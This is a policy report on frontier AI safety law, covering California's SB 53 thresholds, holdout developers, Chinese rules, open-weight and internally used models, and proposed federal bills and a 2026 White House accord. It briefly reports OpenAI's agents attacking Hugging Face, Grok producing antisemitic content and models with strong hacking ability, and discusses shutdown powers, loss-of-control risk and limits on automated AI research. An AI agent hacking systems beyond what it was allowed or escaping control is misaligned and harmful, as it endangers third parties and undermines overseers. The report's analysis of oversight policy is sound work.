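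A low score also doesn't necessarily mean a high risk, because the leaders' models are more capable. Suppose that, without safeguards, a leading lab's model would cause 100 units of expected harm and a holdout's weaker model would cause 40. If the leader's safeguards prevent 90 per cent of the harm and the holdout's prevent 25 per cent, the leader's model would cause 10 units and the holdout's would cause 30. If the holdout copied the leader's safeguards, its model would cause only 4.

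If the leader's model is instead four times as dangerous as the holdout's, the leader leaves 40 units, more than the holdout, but bringing the holdout up to the leader's standard still prevents 26. To prevent as much, the leader would have to raise its success rate from 90 to 96.5 per cent, and perhaps nobody knows how. Existing methods can therefore prevent more risk at the holdout even when the leader poses more risk overall.

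This reasoning is strongest for misuse, where developers can copy existing classifiers and access controls, and much weaker for loss of control. No company scored above D+ for its preparations against the most extreme risks, and the experts called even the better efforts "entirely inadequate". Copying the leaders' methods will not help much if those methods do little to prevent loss of control.

Events in 2026 also suggest that risk comes from the leading developers. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic restricted access to one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability. By the time another developer reaches the same capability, others may have fixed some of the vulnerabilities. Holdouts therefore plausibly pose the greatest avoidable risk of misuse, but probably not of loss of control.

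### Five kinds of holdout

"Holdout" covers companies in very different legal positions.

| Kind | Example | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered firm with a thin framework | xAI | Must publish and follow a framework, but chooses what it promises |
| Firm that breaks its own framework | OpenAI, if the Midas Project is right | Faces fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Firm below a threshold | A well-funded lab with no revenue | Has few duties, or none |
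| Foreign or open-weight developer | DeepSeek | Has duties only above the computing threshold, and they are hard to enforce |
| Developer that keeps a model for internal use | Any lab with an unreleased model | Sends the state confidential summaries if its revenue is high enough |

SB 53 applies most directly to companies that break their own frameworks. But outsiders can only tell that a company has broken a promise if the promise was precise. As a result, the best-documented lapses are by Anthropic and OpenAI, and a company with a vague framework can look more compliant than either.

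### Working through the thresholds

SB 53 requires a framework only from a "large frontier developer", which passes both of the law's thresholds. Both are broader than they first appear. In the text reproduced by AGORA, the 10²⁶ operations include any later fine-tuning, and the law covers a developer as soon as it starts to train such a model. The $500 million in revenue is for the previous calendar year and includes affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it or share its owner.

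| Developer | Above 10²⁶ operations? | Above $500 million? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes, judging by its claim to comply with the law | Yes, counting affiliates such as the social network X | All duties |
| Meta | Probably | Yes, many times over | All duties |
| Alibaba Cloud | Unclear | Yes, counting the rest of Alibaba | All duties if a model crosses the line |
| DeepSeek | Not as of October 2025 | Unclear | None for those models |
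| Safe Superintelligence | Unclear | No product as of April 2025 | A few duties at most |

DeepSeek's models of late 2025 were far below the compute threshold. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) noted that the law would not cover them, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. By a common rule of thumb, the number of training operations is six times the number of parameters active for each word fragment, multiplied by the number of fragments in the training data. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, the basis of those later versions, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's. This estimate does not apply to V4, the new generation DeepSeek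 has since released.

The computing threshold is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, because more efficient training lowers the computing power needed for a given ability. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, and SB 53 does not appear to count the larger model's training towards the small one's total.

The revenue threshold leaves a different gap, because a developer can raise enough money to train a very large model without having any revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At $2 an hour, the run would cost about $140 million, so $3 billion would pay for about 20 of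 them.

If such a lab crossed the computing threshold, it would have to report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about any model it released. But it would not need a framework or a summary of its risk assessments. The penalty section of SB 53, in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026), begins with "A large frontier developer that fails", so a smaller developer appears to face no fine under the law even if it ignores the duties above.

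Legislators widened this gap late in the process. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and they take effect only if the legislature passes them. Legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies, or those behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future, which may require more legislation.

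Brookings reports a worry that companies will stay just below the computing threshold or arrange their business to avoid the revenue threshold. A company could not get under the revenue threshold by splitting in two, because the law adds affiliates' revenue together, but it could stay under by taking money from a rich investor who does not gain control. Few companies that can train a frontier model are likely to turn away revenue to avoid writing a framework, so labs that have not yet tried to earn revenue are a more realistic concern.

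### What SB 53 changed at xAI and Meta

xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, is the best test of whether SB 53 can move a covered holdout. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, used it as the example of a lab that the law would compel to be more open. xAI had published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, which did not appear until August. Critics also complained about its opaque safety testing.

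On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI replaced that document with one that it says "complies with" the new law (xAI, 2025). Another version took effect on 30 June 2026. The timing and the reference to the statute are strong evidence that SB 53 caused at least the December revision, though it did not cause xAI to adopt a framework in the first place.

xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the index between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. The experts found "gaping holes" in its testing, including no data on whether its models could automate AI research, and no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. The criticism of xAI's framework may be out of date, because the index lists the August 2025 version rather than the December one, but the criticism of its testing does not depend on the version.

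A better framework would not have prevented xAI's best-known failures. xAI took Grok offline after it produced antisemitic content, and the index cites reports that people used it to create sexualised images of minors. Both failures are serious, but neither is a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

Information from inside the company could help regulators judge a thin framework. A former xAI engineer alleges that he was fired after raising safety concerns about Grok (Mullick, 2026). SB 53 would protect an engineer in this position only if the job included managing the risk of critical incidents.

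Meta improved, rising from sixth to fourth in the index. Its new Advanced AI Scaling Framework, published in April 2026, covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The experts praised the framework's analysis of how attacks might happen, but complained that Meta does not disclose its thresholds, gives its board no power over releases and has retreated from earlier promises to pause. Keeping a threshold secret helps a company that the state could fine for crossing it, because outsiders cannot tell when the company has done so.

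The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks from Meta, xAI and the three leaders to approaching deadlines in the United States and the EU. Its *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records that Meta lobbied against SB 1047, opposed New York's RAISE Act through industry groups and supported federal preemption. xAI took no public position on SB 53.

SB 53 seems to have lengthened existing frameworks more than it produced new ones. Five of the nine companies in the index had a framework in June 2026, and all five were already on METR's list in December 2025. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral still had none.

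Developers also responded unevenly to the EU's Code of Practice in the summer of 2025. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that refuses must still show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's duties. Mistral signed the whole Code but has no public framework. It may have an unpublished one, because the Code does not always require publication.

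### What China requires of its developers

Chinese developers have held out against publishing safety frameworks, but they are regulated. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes rules stricter than California's in one important respect. Since August 2023, a company has had to register its model and pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. No American state requires such government approval.

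The assessment mostly concerns other dangers. A model must uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and respect individual rights. A recommended national standard from April 2025 lists 31 risks, mainly about content, fairness and reliability. Official guidance on AI safety discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but is not binding. An update to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 added general language on assessing and monitoring AI risks.

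Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. They agreed to test models before release and to give more attention to misuse in "frontier fields". DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication, but has not published the results. The commitments resemble the White House pledges of 2023 more than a safety framework, because they include no plan for what a company will do if a test goes badly.

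In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a fuller framework that could serve as a model for Chinese developers, with "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can stop development or release. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators make such frameworks compulsory and require tests for catastrophic risks. China already checks models before release, so adding those tests might be easier there than creating a licensing system in the United States. The decision would rest with Chinese regulators, since California cannot compel them.

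### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese labs. The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months rather than years.

A lag of that size limits what safeguards at the leading labs can achieve. If the lag is six months, a dangerous ability that a lab restricts in April could be available by October to anyone with enough computing power, and users can train away the refusals built into a downloaded model. Software companies can still use those six months to fix vulnerabilities, but the delay is less useful against biological weapons, since new vaccines and better monitoring usually take longer.

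Although the state laws also cover foreign developers, California would struggle to collect a fine from one with no American assets. The state could put pressure on American firms that run a downloaded model for their customers, but SB 53 does not appear to cover most of them. The law defines a frontier developer by how much computing power the developer itself has used to train a model. A firm that slightly adjusts a downloaded model has not used enough to meet the threshold, even if the model's original developer did.

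The 1912 match law dealt with foreign holdouts by banning imports, which customs officers could enforce by inspecting shipments at ports. No equivalent control exists for a model file that thousands of people have already copied.

### Models that stay inside the lab

SB 53 counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it. A developer that uses a model only for its own research therefore does not have to publish a report on it, however capable the model is. Large developers send the state summaries about internal use, but these are exempt from public records requests.

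This matters most for the leading labs, which often use their strongest models internally before release. OpenAI told the index's researchers that outside testing was "only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, so others may do the same or worse. The word "holdout" fits poorly here, because there is no established good practice to adopt.

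According to Pho, SB 53 did not require the attack on Hugging Face to be reported, an omission Senator Scott Wiener called a mistake. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the original bill, asked for a tougher law in August.

Coverage is weakest for developers that have little revenue and use their models only internally. A lab with no revenue and no released models could train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations without publishing anything about it or sending the state any assessment. It would have to report only critical safety incidents, which the law defines narrowly.

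### Remedies aimed at holdouts

No single change would affect every kind of holdout. The table compares four that legislators could consider.

| Remedy | Thin frameworks | Firms below the thresholds | Foreign and open-weight developers | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum content for frameworks | Strong effect | None unless the thresholds change | Weak | Strong if the minimum covers it |
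| Conditions on market access | Strong effect | Strong if there is no revenue line | Works on hosted services, not downloads | None |
| Government purchasing rules | Affects firms that want contracts | Same | Weak | Weak |
| Liability for harm | Moderate | Moderate | Weak without American assets | Moderate |

#### Minimum content

A legal minimum is the most direct answer to weak frameworks, and the EU Code comes closest to setting one. Companies that sign it must define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, include at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models will pass it. They must always consider the four risks the Code specifies.

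Legislators could draw most of the content of a minimum standard from the composite of best existing practices that Stelling and colleagues calculated. If they set the minimum somewhere below that composite, it would change little at Anthropic and a great deal at xAI. The law would still codify what labs already do, but it would codify the best practice rather than the mere existence of a document.

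California may be able to do part of this without a new statute. Ziosi and colleagues note that the state still has to decide how detailed a framework must be when it carries out SB 53. A detailed list of requirements could soon be out of date, or companies could treat it as all they need to do. Requiring measurable thresholds and a stated response to crossing them would largely avoid both problems, because the developer would still choose the tests.

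#### Market access

A government can also bar a company from offering a model until it meets certain conditions. China's registration system, which DeepSeek and Alibaba already operate under, shows that this is workable. Even a company indifferent to a $1 million fine would have a reason to comply, because losing the whole market would cost it far more.

But a company can also stay out of a jurisdiction. In June 2026 a GovAI report by John Lidiard and colleagues examined cases in which frontier developers had delayed new models in the EU and UK or not released them there. Regulation is only one possible reason for such delays. A single American state would have less leverage than the EU. Blocking a hosted service also would not stop anyone from downloading an open-weight model. Government could instead put duties on the cloud companies that run open-weight models. SB 1047 had duties for computing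 providers, as CSIS notes, but they applied to large training runs rather than to models already in use.

Whether a rule of this kind affects holdouts depends on its details. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing before release for models "at the true frontier". This would apply to the leaders first. A developer six months behind with much weaker safeguards might escape testing, unless the government kept the capability threshold fixed as the frontier advanced.

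#### Government purchasing

Governments could buy only from developers that meet a safety standard, as the American government did with cars before 1967. This would need no new regulator and could affect some of the lowest-scoring companies. For example, defence work accounts for 10 to 15 per cent of Mistral's revenue, so the French armed forces could insist that it publish a safety framework.

But the government may want its suppliers to take fewer precautions. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic refused and lost the contract. xAI has offered the military its systems "without ideological constraints". Purchasing rules will help only if the government values a supplier's precautions more than its willingness to drop them.

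#### Liability

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) notes that SB 53 does not make developers liable for harm that others cause with their models. Ordinary negligence law may still apply, and it has no computing or revenue threshold. It is also unusually well suited to developers that do less than their peers. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a tug owner was liable for lacking a precaution that others had already taken. A court could similarly use the leading developers' published frameworks as evidence of what a careful developer can do.

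A company cannot pay more than it has. If a lab with $200 million in assets causes $1 billion of damage, its owners lose at most a fifth of what the public loses, so they have too little reason to prevent the damage. This problem is worst for the small labs that SB 53 does not cover. Compulsory insurance would reduce the problem if any insurer would sell it. An insurer would also want to see a lab's safety plan before setting a price, even if the lab had no revenue and no model on the market.

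## Rules that would go beyond current lab practice

None of the three states' frontier AI laws lets the government stop a developer from releasing a model. As of early December 2026, three federal proposals would give it that power, and one of them would also let a regulator limit how fast a developer's models improve. If Congress passed any of the three as written, AI safety law would do more than codify what labs already do. So far, though, the federal government has relied mostly on voluntary measures, chiefly an executive order in June and an accord that six companies signed in September.

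### What moved the debate

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory approval for advanced AI systems, which would stay off the market until they met safety criteria under a Department of Energy testing programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had tried for months to find a Democratic partner for a bill that would override state AI laws. LawAI, a legal research organisation, reports that Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan joined him after Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026. She wrote that the model's hacking ability had motivated her.

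In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The same month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement Pacing the Frontier. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research.

The public was also worried. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026), 73 per cent of respondents feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development.

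Early in 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell co-sponsored a bill under which a federal centre would have developed voluntary testing standards. In October she went further and proposed federal safety standards, continuous testing by government and outside groups, and independent audits to confirm that developers complied. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes an aide who said that penalties could be civil or criminal. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, so she may well chair it when her party takes control of Congress in January.

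This concern had produced no federal law by December. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September. In the Senate, Hawley, John Kennedy and Bernie Sanders had competing proposals. Kennedy wanted an AI kill switch, and Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the Senate proposals.

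### The June order and the September accord

President Trump signed the executive order in early June. That week, Obernolte and Trahan's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) described it as calling for "voluntary participation" by developers, who would submit frontier models to the government for a 30-day review. Several leading developers already had agreements to let the government test their models, so the order largely built on existing practice.

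The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence came out of a lunch at the White House on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), though some reports list SpaceX in place of xAI. The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. They also said they would work to stop their AI tools from hacking into other systems.

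Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly had the idea for the accord and drafted it. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg discussed it with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, then sent a text round before the lunch. Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped to gather support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed, although both had signed the White House commitments in 2023.

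The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", set no penalties or dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the six companies had agreed with its AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

| What each company has agreed to do | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Give some of its own staff the job of watching over model safety | December 2026 |
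| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to check compliance | January 2027 |

These are still voluntary, and the last is only an aim. A company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract, because there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. The companies also write their own internal standards, so an auditor may have as little to check as under a vaguely worded safety framework.

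Even so, the accord could change how later laws look. Illinois's audit requirement went beyond what labs were doing when the governor signed it in July 2026. If the six companies hire auditors by the end of December, auditing will be existing practice a year before the Illinois duty begins, and someone comparing the law with lab practice in 2028 could easily conclude that Illinois had codified an industry habit. That would be misleading, because the companies agreed to audits after Illinois had required them and while Congress was considering several bills. This sequence doesn't prove that Illinois caused the change, and the summer's hacking incidents explain it at least as well.

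The accord may also make a federal law less likely. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu reports that Sacks treated the matter as settled. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic but stressed that the accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg also called it "a start". The accord's text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which is consistent with both views.

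### Whether developers already need approval

Accounts of the present system conflict. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a proposed licensing law would in effect formalise the Trump administration's "current approach", which implies that developers already need permission to release a model. But Basu describes the government's policy as industry self-regulation.

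The documents support Basu on the law, since neither the June order nor the accord creates a general duty to obtain approval. Developers' participation in the June order's review is voluntary, and the accord has no penalty for a company that releases a model against its auditor's advice.

The government has more power in practice than a voluntary review suggests. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* states that the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. It describes this use of the law as awkward and calls on Congress to pass one written for the purpose. Developers that know about the shutdown have good reason to satisfy officials before releasing anything.

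The federal bills imply that the government has other ways to stop a model. An earlier version of one, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would have made its emergency orders the "exclusive means" by which federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). That clause would have little purpose if officials had no other means.

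Approval is probably best described as voluntary in law but risky to ignore. That is still very different from licensing, under which every covered developer has to wait for a decision and can find out what standard it must meet. An occasional order under an export law applies only to the models officials choose to act against. A single episode, reported by a congressman promoting his own bill, is also weak evidence of a settled system.

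### How the three federal bills compare

The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models. Trahan leads the revised FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy are still drafting and seeking comments on the SAFE AI Act. Maloy is the only Republican among these sponsors.

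The comparison below follows Hashim and colleagues. The last column sets the bills against what developers are publicly known to do.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Does any lab do this today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company, before internal use as well as release | Partly: outside testing is voluntary, and no lab has government evaluators clear models before internal use |
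| Power to block a release | Yes | Yes | Yes | No lab has given an outside body a veto |
| Licence before release | No | Yes | No, but models must meet government safety standards | No |
| Limits on capability growth | No | No | Yes, if the regulator sets them | No |
| Liability | Not a main feature | Not a main feature | Developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others | No lab has accepted this in advance |
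| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force | Not applicable |

#### Blocking and licensing

Licensing a release differs from blocking one mainly in what happens while the government is still deciding. Suppose officials need 60 days to judge a new model. Under a licensing law, the developer has to wait 60 days even if the model is safe. If the government only has a power to block, the developer can release the model on the first day unless officials already have a case against it. Licensing therefore delays safe models, while a power to block can let a dangerous one out before anyone has understood it. This matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

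The July version of FRONTIER shows how a blocking power might work. A developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the blocking order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Each violation would cost up to $10 million per day, and deliberate violations would be crimes. A company that ignored an order for 30 days could owe $300 million for a single violation, compared with the $1 million that California can seek under SB 53.

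That version also put developers in tiers. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish reports and disclose incidents. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July text, the audit and framework duties applied to "large" developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The revenue threshold is a tenth of California's, so it would cover more companies. If a developer has to meet both conditions, a well-funded lab with no revenue would still be exempt from those duties.

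#### Testing before internal use

The SAFE AI Act draft is stricter on evaluation than the other two because government staff would test models themselves, before the company used them internally. OpenAI has acknowledged finishing outside tests only after a period of broad internal use, so the draft would require it to reverse that order. The draft would also cover models that a developer never releases, which the state laws do little about.

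In Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, and said that legislation was necessary to require them of all companies. Like the argument for railway couplers, this one is about holdouts. His bill goes much further, because even a developer with excellent monitors would need approval for each release.

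#### Limits on how fast models improve

The SAFE AI Act draft is the first bill to directly address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require developers to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

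No lab accepts such limits now. The closest existing commitment is Anthropic's conditional promise to delay a model that could automate AI research. The employees who signed Pacing the Frontier asked for help developing methods of pacing, which suggests the methods are not ready. A less ambitious bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only direct CAISI to track how far AI systems carry out AI research on their own.

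A limit on inputs would be much easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities. If CAISI allowed a developer to increase its training computation no more than, say, threefold each year, an inspector could check this against data centre records. Capability has no agreed unit, so a developer could dispute almost any finding that its models had improved too quickly. But more efficient training methods would let capabilities grow quickly even under a tight limit on computation.

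#### What the bills would codify

Parts of these bills would codify existing practices and requirements. The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Leading developers already publish frameworks, and California already requires large developers to report incidents.

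The bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran would revive SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their systems. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86 per cent of voters supported it.

### What happens to state law

Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, has been the main bargaining point in Congress. Obernolte and Trahan published their first draft, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that Trahan had already received considerable criticism for this.

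Seven weeks later they introduced the FRONTIER Act with a narrower clause, which would have stopped states from imposing certain new catastrophic-risk duties on developers. The revised version does not override stronger state laws, and neither do the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft, which Jacobs calls "a floor – not a ceiling".

Public criticism made each new version of FRONTIER more favorable to state law, but it also seems to have reduced Republican support for the bill. Obernolte was the lead sponsor of the July version, and two other Republicans backed it. He is not formally a sponsor of the new one, although Trahan has said that they are still talking.

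In September, a separate group of senators was still planning to override state laws. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had not decided how much power to give the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined more than a dozen other organisations in a letter urging senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

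That trade is a serious possibility. A federal law with broad preemption and modest duties could leave developers with fewer legal obligations than they have now, for example by removing Illinois's audit requirement. The duties that remained would require nothing beyond what developers already do.

### Whether such a law could pass and work

Some of the conditions that helped earlier laws go beyond industry practice are present today. Politicians in both parties now see AI safety as a way to win votes, much as clean air was in 1970. Moran and Trahan have published advice to their parties on AI for the 2028 presidential election. The incidents of 2026 have also added urgency, though in earlier cases disasters did more to speed up laws than to make them stricter.

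The exhaust law also put a number in the statute, which protected it from sceptical judges, whereas these bills mostly leave the standards to the Commerce Department. Developers could therefore challenge each standard in court, as carmakers and truck makers did with safety rules in the 1970s. The department would find its standards hard to defend because it has few settled methods of testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticised OpenAI's own blueprint for a federal law, finding that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and outside audits relied on methods that "do not yet exist".

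Testing methods may improve if a law creates a market for testing. Independent evaluators would profit from strict requirements, as the makers of catalytic converters did, and would have a reason to develop better methods. But a developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator could favour a lenient one. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would avoid that problem, though the government would have to hire enough people who understand frontier models.

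Another weakness of the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it was signed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Trump signed it on 1 July 2027, the delayed measures would begin in January 2029. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how quickly AI is advancing.

### The case that Congress will cut these bills back

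The states' experience is the best reason to doubt that such rules will become law. Bans on releasing dangerous models failed in California and New York, as did most of the proposed audit requirements. The three federal bills are at a much earlier stage than the state bills were. A bill needs only one sponsor to be introduced, and any that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

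Democratic control of Congress will help them, but they still need Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities in both houses. He has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The Straits Times reports that people who run or invest in AI companies gave some of the biggest personal donations of 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports him. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million. The donations don't prove influence, but they suggest he will listen to the industry. Opponents can also argue that Congress should wait to see whether the accord works.

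Anthropic has already offered legislators a milder draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the state laws' thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but labs could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic confirmed the draft was genuine and called its policies "sensible".

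Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this is much weaker than FRONTIER was at the time and might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. That could happen if the draft's narrow test replaced the broader powers officials already have. The requirement that a risk be imminent is especially limiting, because a model that makes biological weapons easier to build might not lead to an attack for months or years.

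Proposals have nevertheless become stricter since June. Even Anthropic's draft includes a power to block a release, which no state law contains and no lab has volunteered to accept. The most likely federal law would probably require frameworks, incident reports and audits, and add a narrow emergency power. If the companies keep to the accord, they will already be doing most of this by the time Congress votes, and the emergency power will be the main addition. Rules that place government evaluators inside the labs or limit capability growth are much less likely to pass, since they would constrain the leading developers every day rather than only in an emergency.
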